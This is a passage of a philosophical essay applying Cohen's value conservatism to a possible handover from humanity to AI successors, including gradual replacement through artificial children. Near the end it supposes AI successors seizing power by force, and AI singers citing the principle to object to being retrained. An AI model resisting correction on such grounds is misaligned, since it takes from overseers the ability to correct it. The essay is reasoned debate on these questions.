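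The third step is weaker. Cohen's principle protects something only if it exists or is going to exist whatever we choose. At the start, this is true only of the watercolour. The principle counts against replacing it, but gives us no reason to prefer that the second picture last forever rather than be replaced by a third, since neither exists yet and the third would be finer. So at the start, only the first replacement counts as a change for the worse. A century later the second picture is protected, but by then the watercolour is gone. The replacements never all count as changes for the worse at the same time, so transitivity can't be used to link them. The drawback is that the ranking changes as things come into existence, which is what Bader disliked about Cohen's view.

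Another comment replies that conservatives should be moderates, like people who think killing is wrong except in extreme cases. They object to replacing things for marginal gains but can accept that a large enough gain would justify it. This is a good answer to the one-shot example. If −1,000 seems too small a penalty for losing a child, a conservative can increase it without making it infinite.

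But moderation alone doesn't solve the problem of the chain. With *k* = 0.5, a moderate refuses each 1 percent improvement to the picture on the wall but accepts a direct exchange for one that is 60 percent better. If every change a moderate refuses would make the world worse, then each small step would make it worse while the whole series made it better, which violates transitivity. A moderate has to say either that the ranking of worlds depends on what exists, or that the conservative reason is about how to treat existing things and doesn't rank worlds at all.

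### Historical significance

In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Reuben Sass explains how a consequentialist who counts historical significance as valuable can easily decide whether to replace an old building that has become a fire risk. They add the value of its beauty and history to its usefulness to visitors, do the same for a modern replacement, and choose whichever is worth more, without giving the old building extra weight because it already exists.

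Sass looks for a case this test can't handle by supposing that an old building and a new office block are worth exactly the same. If we still have more reason to keep the old building, we should also have more reason to keep it when the new one is worth a thousandth of a unit more. But a consequentialist can reply that people who share this intuition haven't really accepted the stipulation, and still think the old building is worth more.

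The more persuasive cases compare keeping something with creating it. A town has to choose between its cathedral and a theme park, which would bring in money and give bored children something to do. Many people would keep the cathedral. Now suppose the town has no cathedral and has to choose between building one and building the park. Permits for theme parks take so long that the new cathedral would be just as historic as the old one by the time the park opened. In this case, building the park may seem better. Historical significance can't explain the difference, so Sass suggests that our reason to preserve some things is stronger than our reason to create them. The weights might be:

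| | Reason to create it | Reason to preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Cathedral | 90 | 98 |
| Theme park | 95 | 95 |

If a thing's value matches the reason to create it, the park is more valuable than the cathedral by 5. If its value matches the average of the reasons to create it and to keep it, the park is more valuable by 1. Either way, a town that already has the cathedral should keep it, because the reason to keep the cathedral (98) is stronger than the reason to create the park (95).

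The premium here is about 9 percent for the cathedral and zero for the park, so *k* can depend on the kind of thing being valued. That fits how people feel about losses. It would seem odd for an executive to weep over an old office after moving to a slightly better one, but nobody should reproach an art lover for crying over a good painting, even if the artist covered it with a great one.

Sass attributes the difference to the respect we owe a shared heritage. We show this respect by looking after things that connect us with the past, not by producing as many of them as possible. A consequentialist could count respect as one more good to promote, but would then have to explain why producing more historic things doesn't promote it.

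This reason has limits too, since Sass thinks a critical new hospital should usually take priority over a historic building. Respect for heritage protects cathedrals and memorials more clearly than it protects the people who visit them. AI successors who restored every painting in the Louvre might respect human heritage at least as well as humans do. The woman would have to argue that people living out their traditions are part of the heritage, not just its caretakers.

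### AIs that already exist

Cohen's principle doesn't depend on biology, so if engineers build AIs that are valuable for their own sakes, there is a reason to keep those AIs even when the engineers could replace them with better ones. With *k* = 0.5, the people of the valley shouldn't exchange their AI singers for new ones who are only 20 percent better.

Which AIs the conservative reason would protect depends on what can have this kind of value. On the narrowest view Nebel considers, only people and perhaps other sentient beings are worth caring about for their own sakes, so an AI that felt nothing would not be protected. On Nebel's broader view, such an AI might qualify as a remarkable piece of work.

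Our connection to the AIs may also matter. Chappell reports a suggestion that we feel no pull to cherish valuable things so far away that they and we could never affect each other. If so, existence alone may not call for loyalty. But Chappell also imagines an Antarctic lake, frozen over for millennia, whose strange organisms we could make more interesting with radiation. Doing this seems repugnant even though nobody has ever seen them. Perhaps interfering with them creates the connection. If connection does matter, AIs who had lived among us for decades would have a stronger claim to our loyalty than AIs switched on yesterday.

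Once valuable AIs exist, the premium applies to them too, so it no longer favours humans. Suppose we can save either a human village worth 10 or an AI village worth 12. A 50% premium raises these values to 15 and 18, so we should still save the AIs, as we would have without it. Loyalty to humanity might be a reason to save the humans instead, but Cohen's principle wouldn't be. Anyone who wants the premium to keep favouring humans therefore has a reason to be slow to create such AIs.

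### After a handover

The premium determines how strongly Cohen's principle would protect the successors once they had replaced us. Suppose humans are worth 10 and the successors *s*. With a premium of 0.5, the principle permits a handover only if *s* is more than 15. Afterwards, it permits bringing humans back only if *s* is less than about 6.7, because 10 must be more than 1.5*s*. Between those two figures, the principle favours whoever is already there. If successors worth 7 came to power by accident, for example, it would count against restoring humanity even though humans are worth more.

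The symmetry objection is that, after a handover, AI successors would have the same kind of reason to keep their own values. Part of the answer is that their reason wouldn't contradict the human one, because each is a reason to keep what exists at the time. A reason that would arise only after a handover also doesn't count in favour of one now, just as the reason a woman would have to stay with a man once they were married isn't a reason to marry him.

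Successors who seized power are a harder case. A participant in Cohen's workshop contrasted preserving things with being glad that history produced them. We may be glad that the pyramids exist, but nobody should have tolerated the slave labour that built them. Similarly, the principle could give people a reason to keep successors who had taken the world by force, without excusing what they did. Justice might still require the successors to give back some of what they took.

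Chappell suspects that Cohen wouldn't have minded if something more valuable had existed from the beginning instead. So a conservative needn't believe that the universe would have been worse if it had always contained AI successors and never humans. The conservative reason is about what to do now that humans exist.

The successors could also use the principle to resist changes to themselves. If someone wanted to retrain the AI singers to be kinder, the singers could object that the kinder singers wouldn't be the ones who exist now. But they would have to show, as humans would, that the change would replace them rather than improve them. The principle also wouldn't give them a reason to keep any cruelty.

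Quigley argues that neither side can appeal to conservatism to protect its own conservative bias. On this view, the bias needs some further justification, and we often have grounds to revise how strong it is.

### Gradual replacement

Suppose nobody ever decides on a handover, but the share of children who are artificial rises by one percentage point each generation. After a hundred generations, no human children are born.

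The premium by itself doesn't make gradual replacement easier. A single exchange needs a replacement worth more than 1.5 times the original. Three successive exchanges that each met that threshold would end with something worth more than 1.5³, or about 3.4, times the original.

But the premium applies only to things that are valuable for their own sakes, and the parts of a valuable thing may not be. Someone at the workshop also suggested that we could replace one rosebush in a garden with an equally beautiful one and lose nothing, but that replacing the whole garden would be a loss. If so, a gardener who ought to refuse a garden that is 1 percent better could still get it by replacing one bush a week. This loophole gives Cohen a good reason to explain away the judgement that nothing is lost when a single bush is replaced, as he tried to do.

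The conservative principle has a similar loophole for gradual succession. It doesn't protect the human children who might have been born instead of artificial ones. It could still protect humanity as a whole, but humanity seems to survive each small change.

Cohen's principle allows for some change, so it might give no reason to object if every step towards artificial children were organic in the sense of *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*. Yet a long series of such steps can lead somewhere very different. For example, each generation of English speakers has understood its parents, but hardly anyone today can read *Beowulf* without training, and it isn't obvious whether the language of *Beowulf* changed or died.

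If the artificial population at the end of the chain is still humanity, greatly changed, Cohen's principle gives no reason to object. Otherwise, humanity ended somewhere along the way, even if nobody can say in which generation, just as a man who loses his hair one strand at a time still goes bald. The chain is therefore compatible with the principle, but it makes the principle hard to apply, because someone who looks only at the next step may never find one worth stopping.

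Towns have a partial solution to this problem. A council that wants to protect an old street can compare each proposed building with the street as it was when protection began, rather than as it was last year. People could judge the spread of artificial births the same way, by its total effect on human life. They would have to set a limit, and any exact limit would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are. They would also have to update the point of comparison occasionally, or they would prevent the organic change that Cohen accepted.

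Successionists who want to persuade a conservative should therefore propose that AIs join human life and change it from within. If AIs and humans taught each other's children and argued over the same songs for a thousand years, it would be much harder to say that one had replaced the other, especially if some of the children were still human.
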